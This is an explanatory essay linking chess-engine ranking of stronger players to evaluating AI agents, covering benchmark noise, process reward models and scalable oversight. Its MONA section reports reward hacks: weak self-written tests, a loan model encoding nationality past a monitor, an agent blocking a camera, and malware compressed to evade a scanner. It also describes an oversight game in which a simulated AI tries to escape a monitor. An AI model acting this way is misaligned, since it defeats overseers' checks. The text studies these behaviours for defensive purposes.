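Whether Crafty rates a move as best can depend on how deep it searches. In the 17th game of the 1961 championship match, Tal moved a knight and later won. Crafty chose a bishop capture at every depth from 2 to 7 plies, then switched between that capture and two rook moves. It didn't choose Tal's move until it reached 12 plies.

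Over thousands of moves, the ranking was much steadier. At almost every depth, the order was Capablanca, Kramnik, Karpov, Kasparov, Petrosian, Botvinnik, Euwe and Steinitz, with the other champions' positions among them varying. Even searches of two or three plies separated the best and worst scores reasonably well. The researchers also drew 100 random sets of 500 positions for each player and scored every set at each depth. Capablanca had the lowest average loss in 95 percent of these comparisons.

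They then tested which differences were too large to be explained by the choice of positions. For each champion, they drew 30 random samples of 50 positions, allowing repeats, and calculated each sample's average loss. They compared all 91 pairs of champions, using a stricter test than usual because so many comparisons would otherwise produce false positives. The difference was statistically significant for 48 pairs, or 52.7 percent, and almost half of those pairs included Capablanca or Kramnik. Crafty's analysis didn't reliably separate most of the players in the middle of the table.

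Guid describes this test, which used 1,500 draws per player, as conservative. It probably was for Karpov and Botvinnik, who each had more than 5,000 positions. But Fischer had only about 600, and drawing 1,500 times from them made his average look more precise than it was.

A significant difference between two players also shows only that Crafty would probably rank them in the same order if it scored many more of their moves. That order can still be wrong. In the invented example, the reversed ranking would easily pass the same test.

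The researchers tested for bias by comparing Crafty's shallower scores with its 12-ply scores, which they treated as the truth. The shallower scores were off by about the same amount for every champion, so they didn't favor any of them. But every search used the same rules for evaluating a position, so if those rules undervalued Kasparov's attacks at every depth, the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

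### What changed with stronger engines

Other engines provide a better test because they evaluate positions differently. In one position from a 1914 game between Lasker and Capablanca, ten engine versions searching 12 plies gave values from −0.35 to +0.20, so they differed even on which side was ahead.

In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko repeated the study with the stronger engines Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. They first rescored Capablanca, Euwe and Steinitz, using at least 1,000 positions for each, along with more than 20,000 positions from the other champions combined. Capablanca ranked first with every engine at every search depth, followed by the combined group, Euwe and then Steinitz. This is good evidence that Capablanca's high score didn't come from a peculiarity of Crafty.

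They then used Rybka 3 to rank all 14 champions at depths of up to 10 plies. Capablanca and Kramnik still led, and Euwe and Steinitz still came last. But two results changed:

- Crafty had placed Karpov ahead of Kasparov at every depth, and Rybka 3 reversed them.
- Fischer did significantly better with Rybka 3 than with Crafty.

Crafty ranked Karpov and Kasparov in the same order at every search depth, but a stronger engine reversed that order, so agreement across depths proves little. The two players' scores were too close to give much confidence in either order. Fischer's improvement is a bigger problem for Crafty's ranking, which had placed him 11th. Guid and Bratko thought an engine's style might affect the rankings, but only to a limited extent. They concluded that for any two players, the engines either all rate the same one as clearly stronger or all rate them as similar.

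The stronger engines may also misjudge some of the same positions as Crafty, since engines tend to make the same mistakes. All four measured how far a player's moves differed from the engine's, so all four would give a better score to a player who avoided complications.

*Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* (Friedel, 2017) describes a later ranking by the researcher Jean-Marc Alliot, who used Stockfish, a much stronger engine than Crafty, on 640 processors to analyse 26,000 games by world champions. He predicted how each champion would have done against the others in their best years. Magnus Carlsen came first, followed by Kramnik and then Fischer. Capablanca isn't among the ten players in the published table. The stronger engine may not explain why this ranking differs from Crafty's, because Alliot also used different games and a different way of turning errors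 into predicted results.

### Checking the order against Elo ratings

The champions' true order is unknown, so we can't say how often Crafty was right. Players with known Elo ratings allow a more direct check. In *Skill Rating by Bayesian Inference*, Di Fatta, Haworth and Regan used the engine Toga II to score games between players with nearly equal ratings, at seven levels from 2100 to 2700. They limited its search to 10 plies, which they did not think was enough to beat the stronger players in the sample.

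Like Regan and Haworth's intrinsic ratings, their method models the player as a fallible agent, here with only the engine's top ten moves to choose from. The probability of choosing a move is proportional to

(*gap* + 0.1)^(−*c*),

where *gap* is how many pawns worse the move is than the engine's first choice, and *c* represents skill. If *c* is zero, all ten moves are equally likely. The researchers used Bayes' rule to find which values of *c* best fitted the moves that each group played.

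| Players' Elo rating | Estimated *c* | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 1.07 | 1.04–1.10 |
| 2200 | 1.13 | 1.11–1.15 |
| 2300 | 1.16 | 1.14–1.18 |
| 2400 | 1.23 | 1.21–1.25 |
| 2500 | 1.27 | 1.25–1.29 |
| 2600 | 1.30 | 1.27–1.33 |
| 2700 | 1.32 | 1.29–1.35 |

Toga II put all seven groups in the right order. By these estimates, a typical 2100-rated player is 5.6 times as likely to choose the engine's top-ranked move as a move that is 40 centipawns worse, and a 2700-rated player is 8.4 times as likely.

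This is the best evidence that a weaker engine can rank stronger players, because the Elo ratings came from game results, independently of Toga II. But the two smallest differences are at the highest ratings, between 2500 and 2600 and between 2600 and 2700. The best players may be closer in skill, or the engine may be failing to detect some of the differences in their skill.

Ranking groups is also easier than ranking individuals. Each group's estimate came from at least 12,000 moves by many players, so the effects of unusual styles would largely cancel out. Analyzing more of one champion's games does not remove the effect of that player's style on the score.

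### Engines scored by weaker opponents

A good test of Riis's prediction about engines would have one weak engine score several stronger ones whose order is known from their games. *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (Ismail, 2023) comes close to this, using more than 1.7 million games between engines. Each engine's opponent evaluated its moves. Ismail compared the opponent's evaluation just before the engine moved with the opponent's evaluation on the following turn, and counted any improvement for the opponent as a loss for the engine. Losses are measured in expected points, with a win worth one point.

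The strongest engines had negative losses. Stockfish's loss averaged −0.14 points per game across all versions and −0.29 for its best version. A perfect evaluator would never produce a negative loss. Stockfish's opponents must often have overestimated their own positions, then lowered their evaluations after Stockfish moved.

This suggests that a weaker engine can sometimes recognize a strong move after it has been played, even if the engine would not have chosen that move. Centipawn loss would penalize the same move for differing from the weaker engine's choice. Ismail's method avoids this penalty because it doesn't compare the move with the engine's own choice. It gives the weaker engine another turn's worth of information, so it relies partly on what happened next.

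The method still doesn't rank engines reliably, because each engine faced a different set of evaluators. The best version of the little-known engine NagaSkaki averaged −0.23, slightly better than the −0.20 for the best version of Komodo, one of the leading engines. An engine can score too well if its opponents evaluate positions badly. Neither Ismail nor Guid and Bratko had a single weak engine score a range of stronger ones, so their results don't show whether Riis's reverse order would appear.

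### Playing for the engine's approval

The champions in these studies couldn't have known that Crafty would judge them. Ismail examines when players who know the evaluator could gain from that knowledge, using a score equal to the game's result minus the errors an engine finds. The score is safe from manipulation if the player expects the better move to gain at least as much as the extra penalty they expect from the engine for playing it. Ismail warns that this protection can fail when the player is stronger than the engine.

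Suppose a strong player correctly expects to score 0.60 points with a sacrifice and 0.50 with a quiet move, but the engine wrongly values the sacrifice at 0.40 and the quiet move at 0.55. If the player chooses the sacrifice, the engine subtracts 0.15 for the supposed error, leaving an expected score of 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. The quiet move carries no penalty, so the player would get a higher score, 0.50, by choosing the worse move.

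Average centipawn loss is even easier to exploit because it ignores the result of the game. A grandmaster judged only by the loss Crafty calculates could get a perfect score by always playing Crafty's top move, but would then play no better than Crafty.

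## Scoring an AI agent's steps or its results

An AI agent that repairs software makes a series of decisions, much as a chess player does. It reads files, runs commands and edits code, and at the end the program's tests pass or fail. An evaluator can score the steps or only the result. Most published agent benchmarks use the result, usually from a single run of each task.

### Luck between identical runs

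In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much such results vary by chance. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests that check each repair. They combined three language models with two scaffolds (the software through which a model runs commands and edits files) and two settings for the model's randomness. Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 problems ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

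The share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten attempts, although nothing changed from one attempt to the next. Results varied even for models set to always pick the most likely next word, because rounding and parallel computing introduce small differences.

Two runs of the same task usually diverged within the first 1 percent of their text. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical until one wrote "Let me search" and the other wrote "Let me check". The first then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the problem. Searching one file was arguably the worse decision, but chance determined which decision the agent made.

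To compare two agents, an evaluator needs enough runs for the difference between them to stand out from this noise. The number of runs for each agent is about

2 × (2.8 × *σ* / *Δ*)²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of an agent's score between runs and *Δ* is the true difference. The 2.8 allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The median *σ* in the experiment was 1.5 points. At that level, a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs of the whole benchmark by each agent, and a difference of 1 point takes 36. With only one run each, the formula gives a detectable difference of about 6 points, so a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise. The formula also treats the 500 problems as fixed. An agent that is better on these problems might not be better on others.

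An agent's score can vary more between runs when it uses a weaker model. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tests agents that diagnose the causes of system failures. One agent scored 62, 69 and 76 percent in three passes with a weaker model, while no agent's passes differed by more than 4.5 points with a stronger one.

An agent's average score can also be steady while its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent on 32 test cases. The overall score had a standard deviation of less than 1 point out of 100, but on 16 of the cases the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test involving business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

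How much this matters depends on how people use the agent. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 34.4 percent of problems on an average attempt, 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, and 15.5 percent all five times. The 52.9 percent figure is useful to a programmer who can check each attempt and try again, and the 15.5 percent figure to a company that needs the agent to work every time. Poker's luck corrections would require fewer runs, but nobody knows the odds of most of the chance events that affect an agent's result.

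### Right answers from wrong steps

Scoring every step gives an evaluator more information from each run. Researchers call training on these scores process supervision and training on results outcome supervision. The early comparisons used math problems, where the steps are all written out and the answer is easy to check.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a language model on grade-school math problems in two ways. One version learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer, and the other learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. Their error rates were almost the same, at 23.5 and 22.3 percent respectively.

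Human raters then checked the reasoning behind correct answers and found mistakes in 19.8 percent of the solutions from the version trained on answers and 11.4 percent of those from the version trained on full solutions. The raters often disagreed, so the first figure would be 7.9 percent if both had to see a mistake and 31.7 percent if one was enough. In one solution, the model calculated the right number of face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

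A reward model, a second model trained to score solutions, removed many of these mistakes. When the first version trained on its correct answers and a reward model picked its final solutions, 12.4 percent of the correct answers still had flawed reasoning. Training on the solutions the reward model rated highest cut this to 5.5 percent.

This reward model had learned only from final answers, but its verdicts agreed with human judgments of the steps 85 percent of the time and with the correctness of the final answer only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognizing a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warned that the result might be specific to math, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately uses this effect. Its method rewards a checking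 model only for correctly predicting whether an answer is right, and this also improves the model's checking of individual steps.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger comparison, made at OpenAI. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. The researchers trained one scorer on these labels and another on final answers, then used each to choose the best of many attempts at a problem. The scorer trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78.2 percent of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, it was right 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the scorer trained on answers and 61.3 percent for a majority vote.

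The two scorers were trained on different sets of solutions, so part of the gap could have come from the data. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained several scorers on the same solutions with different kinds of labels, and step labels still worked best. They attribute this to step labels showing where a mistake is, rather than only that the solution contains one. However, the people who labeled the steps knew each problem's correct answer, so they weren't judging the reasoning independently of the result.

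A step in a math solution is usually either right or wrong. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that an agent's actions are less clear-cut, so evaluators have to estimate their value from what eventually happens.

### Playing on from the middle

To estimate the value of a point in the middle of a task, an evaluator can have the agent finish the task from there many times and take the share of successes. *AgentPRM* (2025) defines the value of an agent's action in the same way, as the chance of success after taking it. This value corresponds to equity in backgammon, and the reruns correspond to a rollout.

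Suppose an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 reruns from a certain point, but in only 45 of 100 after it decides to rewrite a file. The decision lowered its chance of success by about 15 percentage points. This score compares the decision with what the agent does on average, whereas a backgammon program compares a move with the best alternative. A step can therefore score above zero without being the best one available. The evaluator has to start the second set of reruns after the agent chooses the step but before the outside world responds to it. Otherwise the score will include luck, such as whether a website loaded.

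Reruns take a lot of time. Detecting a fall in the chance of success from 60 to 50 percent at two standard errors takes about 200 reruns from each of the two points. Scoring every step of a 50-step task that precisely would take about 10,000 reruns, averaging 25 steps each. According to *ProAct* (2026), a fairly small language model needs 3 to 6 seconds for each step of a game. At that speed, the reruns would take 9 to 17 days if run one after another.

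Evaluators can save time by looking only for the first mistake. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a method that tests the middle of a failed solution, then the middle of whichever half contains the mistake, and so on. For 50 steps, this requires reruns from about six points instead of 50. The method assumes that a solution can't recover after the first mistake, but a software agent can often notice an error and undo it.

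*ProAct* saves time by finishing the game with random moves. In the puzzle game 2048, a random player can complete more than 1,000 games in under 3 seconds. But the evaluator is then measuring how good a move is when random play follows it, so a move that prepares a long plan may look worthless if the random player never carries out the plan.

The same problem arises when a language model finishes the task, because a strong model may recover from a bad step and a weak one may fail after a good step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, had a model finish each solution eight times from every step and counted the step as correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer. If the model has a 10 percent chance of recovering from a wrong step, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 −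 0.9⁸, or 57 percent, so the wrong step will probably count as correct. A sound step in a problem so hard that the model succeeds only 10 percent of the time is just as likely to be counted as correct.

Zhang and colleagues trained scorers on labels from reruns, from a language model that judged each step directly, and from people. They tested how well each scorer found mistakes and chose among eight solutions. The mistake-finding score in the table combines the share of flawed solutions in which the scorer located the first mistake with the share of sound solutions it accepted.

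| Source of labels | Training examples | Finding mistakes | Correct answers chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Of the three scorers, the one trained on reruns was the worst at finding mistakes but slightly better than the others at choosing correct answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is because solutions often reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, so a scorer that overlooks the flaws is not penalized when only answers count. None of the three beat a majority vote, which was right 66.2 percent of the time. Reruns were still useful as a check on the judge. A scorer trained only on examples where the reruns and the judge agreed about the location of the mistake matched the judge's performance with about 40 percent of the data.

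Evaluators can also choose a different model to finish the task after a given step. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a method by Setlur and colleagues that gives a step extra credit for the progress it allows a different model to make. This could help when the agent nearly always succeeds, because its own reruns would give almost every step the same value.

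For many real tasks, reruns aren't possible at all. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, note that an agent can't go back to the moment before it sent an email or deleted a file. They propose a score that needs no reruns. It compares the probability that a trained model gives to an action with the probability from an earlier version of the same model, before training by trial and error:

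score = *β* × ln(probability after training / probability before training),

where *β* is a constant that reflects how strongly the training discouraged large changes. If training raised the probability of an action from 10 to 30 percent, the score is 1.1*β*. If it lowered the probability from 20 to 10 percent, the score is −0.69*β*.

Oh and colleagues prove that this score equals the advantage of the action over the average one, provided that training has found the best possible policy for its reward, which real training only approximates. In their tests, the score still predicted an agent's success or failure better than several scorers built for the purpose. But it can't reveal a bad habit that training rewarded. Outside evaluators can also rarely use it, because most developers don't release the earlier version.

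### Rewarding a forecast

Developers also use scores to train agents, which gives an agent an incentive to exploit any flaw in the scores, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Scoring steps doesn't prevent this, because a model trained directly against a learned step scorer can exploit that scorer's mistakes, as *VeriGate* (2026) warns.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method meant to prevent reward hacks that take more than one step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that come after it, so an agent can learn to take a harmless-looking step that makes cheating possible later. MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", gives each action credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. The overseer makes the forecast without seeing what happens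 next.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned rewards for correct tests, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, which used the same scores, the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

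In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way never triggered the monitor, but it learned to describe otherwise identical applicants more negatively if their nationality predicted rejection. This let it score higher than is possible without using nationality. The MONA model scored close to that limit.

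The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after one box went in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one of the two boxes and collect points for both. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried replacing the overseer's forecast in the loan experiment with a rerun, in which a fixed copy of the model finished the task and the result became the first step's score. The hack returned, as the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to the profitable decision. Reruns can therefore bring back the problem that step scoring was meant to avoid, because they reward a step for leading to a good result even when it does so by cheating.

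MONA doesn't stop an agent from cheating in a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still have written code that listed the expected answers to its tests. MONA also reduces performance somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players took AlphaGo's move for a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. A human overseer would not have approved of it in advance, so a MONA agent would have had little chance of learning it.

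An agent trained this way can still surpass its overseer. If the overseer accurately forecasts what an expert would go on to achieve after each possible step, an agent that always takes the highest-rated step will do at least as well as the expert. A weak overseer may not be able to make such accurate forecasts. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended MONA only for future systems with strongly superhuman abilities, because they thought developers could still catch most reward hacking in existing ones.

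### When the result is enough

Judging play in Go doesn't require an overseer's forecasts, because the rules settle who won and a player can't fake a win. Uesato and colleagues suggest, as a general rule, scoring results when a reliable and complete measure of success exists and scoring steps otherwise.

Some mathematical results meet this standard almost perfectly. The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that take several numbers and produce equally many new ones using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Under the conjecture, if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, the function can be reversed, so two different inputs never give the same output. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample with three inputs that came from work by the AI system Claude Fable.

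Its determinant is always −2, yet it turns (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) into the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check part of this by hand. If the inputs are *x*, *y* and *z*, the third output is

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

For the second set of inputs this is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, and the other two sets also give 0. The mathematician Terence Tao calls the full check "extremely quick" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also confirmed it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

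A random guess would have almost no chance of passing. Tao explains that the determinant could have had about 1,300 terms that vary with the inputs, and all of them had to cancel. The function would disprove the conjecture even if somebody had found it by luck, so an evaluator doesn't need to know how the AI found it. But the result doesn't show how often the same system fails on similar problems. Measuring that would take repeated attempts, as with the software agents.

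### Harm that is rare, late or hidden

An agent's results are harder to trust when the agent can influence the test of its own work, as the programming experiment shows. The code did pass the tests, so checking more of the same results wouldn't have helped. The evaluator needed better tests, or needed to judge the tests the agent had written.

Rare harm is hard to see in results even when the agent isn't cheating. Suppose an agent upgrades databases without making a backup first, and one upgrade in 1,000 destroys the data. The first 300 upgrades have a 74 percent chance of all going well. An evaluator would need to watch about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If the agent also earned a small reward for speed, training on results would probably teach it to skip the backup. Someone scoring the steps could object to the missing backup on the first upgrade.

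Other harm comes too late to affect the score. A loan may take years to go bad, and the agent that approved it could have handled thousands of others by then. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant that gradually changes what its users want so that they become easier to please. Satisfaction ratings would rise, and nobody could point to a clear result as the harm.

Monitoring for bad behavior helps, but using the monitor's verdicts as a training reward can make the behavior harder to find. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that earns money by sending malicious software and loses reward whenever a scanner detects the software. Ordinary training might teach the agent to compress the file so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this unless the overseer thought compressing the file was useful in itself. The overseer wouldn't have to know about the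 trick, but would still have to recognize a step that was visibly harmful on its own.

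## Weaker evaluators judging stronger AI systems

The chess engine Crafty could rank players stronger than itself in roughly the right order if its mistakes were mostly unrelated to theirs and it scored thousands of moves. People and programs that check the work of strong AI systems depend on the same conditions. The closest AI equivalent to Crafty is an answer key written by people who are worse at the task than the agent.

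### An answer key with mistakes

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Nearly all the answers were numbers, or short lists of numbers, that would be hard to guess, and the researchers compared them with the solutions of the experts who set the problems.

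In *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, Tabarrok (2026) quotes Suvrat Raju, one of the researchers, as saying that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the "late eighties". When the team looked into the apparent mistakes, the model insisted that its answers were right. The experts rechecked their calculations and found subtle errors in several of them. Against the corrected answer key, Astra had solved 49 of the 50 problems, or 98 percent.

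If the first score was 88 percent, or 44 of the 50 problems, then five of the experts' answers were wrong, and even a perfect agent would have scored only 90 percent. Guid and Bratko's formula agrees with this. When wrong answers almost never coincide, an agent's apparent success rate is its true rate multiplied by that of the experts' answer key. Here the agent's true rate is 0.98 and the key's is 0.9, which gives about 88 percent.

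Errors in an answer key matter more as agents improve. If the key is right 90 percent of the time and an agent is right 60 percent of the time, about 13 percent of the answers marked wrong are actually correct. If the agent is right 98 percent of the time, about 83 percent of the answers marked wrong are correct.

The experts settled each dispute by rechecking their own work, so Tabarrok goes a little too far in concluding that the AI's answers had become the ground truth for testing the experts. They had good reason not to accept the model's answers without checking. In a second test without web search, Astra failed three more problems, including two that it wrongly rejected as unsolvable.

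Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can only raise a score. If an expert and an agent had made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as correct and nobody would have rechecked it. Two random errors are unlikely to produce the same long number, but errors aren't always random. On one problem, three of the weaker agents working without web search all calculated lengths where the problem required areas. With web search, two of them applied formulas from a paper about five dimensions unchanged to the four-dimensional problem. Some of the experts had also used AI tools to prepare their solutions, so the answer key and the agents weren't entirely independent.

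Other answer keys have similar problems. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used experts to re-grade models' answers and found broken evaluations. It also found that leading benchmarks were close to saturation.

### When no calculation settles the dispute

The relative quality of two research proposals cannot be checked like a calculation, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the opinions of experienced AI safety researchers as the reference. The researchers rated proposals written by a language model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement was 53 percent before the discussion and 68 percent among revised preferences that the researchers held with strong confidence. Some of the earlier disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

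The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Other researchers' scores ranked the proposals in the same order an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best language model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did so 60 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points, which is barely better than chance.

The model could be a better judge than the researchers whose labels it is scored against. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better and that the researchers err independently and equally often. Two researchers who are each right 87 percent of the time will agree about 77 percent of the time. A perfect judge would then score 87 percent on the test, and a model that scored 60 percent would really be right about 64 percent of the time. Independent mistakes in the labels therefore hide very little of the model's ability,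 but shared mistakes could hide much more. If most of the field overrated a fashionable technique, a model that correctly accounted for its flaw would lose a point every time.

Another test of research judgment, *rTaste* (2026), asked agents to read a new paper, propose five inexpensive experiments, forecast their results and choose the best experiment. The forecasts were more accurate than a base rate, but there was no evidence that the chosen experiment was better than the one the agent had written first.

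### Measuring shared mistakes

If two models often give the same answer, they may both be right, or they may share the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure, CAPA, that corrects for the agreement one would expect from accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

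Chance agreement has the same formula as the apparent success rate in Guid and Bratko's chess model, *P* × *C* + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *C*) / *N*. Here *P* and *C* are the two models' accuracies, and *N* is the number of wrong options per question. Guid and Bratko's defense of Crafty in effect assumed a similarity of 0. A copy of Crafty that always chose the same moves would have a similarity of 1.

Two models that are each right 70 percent of the time on questions with nine wrong options should agree by chance on 0.49 + 0.09/9 = 50 percent of questions. If they agree on 75 percent, their similarity is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option. Otherwise, two models that put 51 and 49 percent on the same option would appear to disagree completely, although their probabilities are almost identical.

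A small similarity between the judge and an agent can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge with 70 percent accuracy marks an answer correct whenever it matches the judge's own. An agent that is right 80 percent of the time and has a similarity of zero to the judge will score about 57 percent. A weaker agent that is right 70 percent of the time will score higher if its similarity to the judge is above about 0.13.

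Goel and colleagues tested for this effect by having nine language models mark free-form answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured similarity and true accuracy separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same 8,707 questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84.

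Part of this relationship is legitimate, because accurate models agree with accurate judges. But it remained when the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41 percent of the time and the Llama model 51 percent. Barring a model from judging its own answers therefore doesn't remove the bias, because it can still overrate answers from a closely related model.

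The researchers then grouped 130 models by accuracy and, within each group, measured how similar each model was to models from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the trend. This is a correlation among models available by early 2025, on multiple-choice tests, so it doesn't show that greater ability causes mistakes to converge or that the trend must continue.

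If it continues, asking several models for a verdict will help less. When three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority verdict is right about 90 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time, and their agreement makes the wrong verdicts look more convincing.

The more recent *TIGER* (2026) found close agreement among models about research ideas. It trained programs to predict the preferences of three language models and two PhD researchers. Programs trained on the preferences of Gemini 3.7 or Claude Haiku predicted the other model's choices about 91 percent of the time. The same programs predicted the two researchers' choices only 46 to 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Programs trained on one researcher predicted the other about 75 percent of the time.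 Two researchers don't represent a whole field, and differences of taste aren't necessarily mistakes. Still, asking both Gemini and Haiku for an opinion would add little to asking just one of them.

### People who have seen the agent's answer

Human evaluators may at first make different mistakes from the agent, then adopt the agent's mistakes after seeing its answer. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes, can affect evaluators who expect a strong agent to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people who knew that a model was usually but not always right.

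In the first study, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-4, which was right on 75 percent of them. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading both sides helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the second study, people became more confident in the model's long answers after searching the web to check them, even when the answers were wrong. Guidance from the model on how to do the research gave no overall advantage either.

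It is hard to improve on simply trusting a good model. Suppose it is right 75 percent of the time on two-option questions, and a person overrules a share *a* of its wrong answers and a share *b* of its right ones. The person's accuracy is

0.75 × (1 − *b*) + 0.25 × *a*,

which is above 75 percent only if *a* is more than three times *b*. If the model is right 98 percent of the time, *a* must be more than 49 times *b*. Someone who catches half of that model's mistakes will do more harm than good by also overruling just 2 percent of its correct answers.

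An earlier study by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, because people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed its data and found that, on factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if they continued past one exchange with the model. The gains from working together may have come largely from people simply answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. In that case, the person's contribution would depend on knowing things the model doesn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

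Annie Duke's poker group hid a player's choice as well as the result. Similarly, an evaluator could write down an answer before seeing the AI agent's. This would preserve whatever independence the evaluator has, but it can't help an evaluator who has no idea how to solve the problem.

### How large the gap can be

The players in Guid and Bratko's model aren't trying to fool the evaluator. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when the agent works against the evaluator, in four games between language models:

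- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret attacker among them.
- In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models and decides which side is correct.
- In Backdoor Code, the agent hides a flaw in a program and the evaluator looks for it.
- In Wargames, a simulated AI tries to escape from a company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

Each model played both roles and received a separate Elo rating for each. As in chess, the probability that an evaluator rated *E* beats an agent rated *A* is

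1 / (1 + 10^((*A* − *E*) / 400)).

The researchers then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, taken from a public leaderboard where people compare models' answers. In their model of the relationship, a player below some level of ability plays very badly, then improves steadily as ability rises, until further ability makes no difference. The rates of improvement matter more than the gap itself, because oversight gets easier if evaluators improve faster than agents as both become more capable, and harder if they improve more slowly.

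On three of the four sets of questions in Debate, the judges improved with general ability while the debaters' success at misleading them stayed about the same. On the fourth, both were mostly flat. In Backdoor Code, the agents improved much faster than the evaluators. Stronger models were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, but they weren't better at hiding a working one.

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the agent were 400 points stronger in general ability than the first evaluator. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, and that model then evaluates the next. With the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were 51.7 percent for Debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames.

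Intermediate steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the agent is 500 points stronger, skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, and the game gives evaluators a 200-point advantage. The formula gives a 15 percent chance of success in one step. With two steps, each evaluator faces a gap of 50 points after its advantage and succeeds 43 percent of the time, so both succeed 18 percent of the time. With three steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 16 percent.

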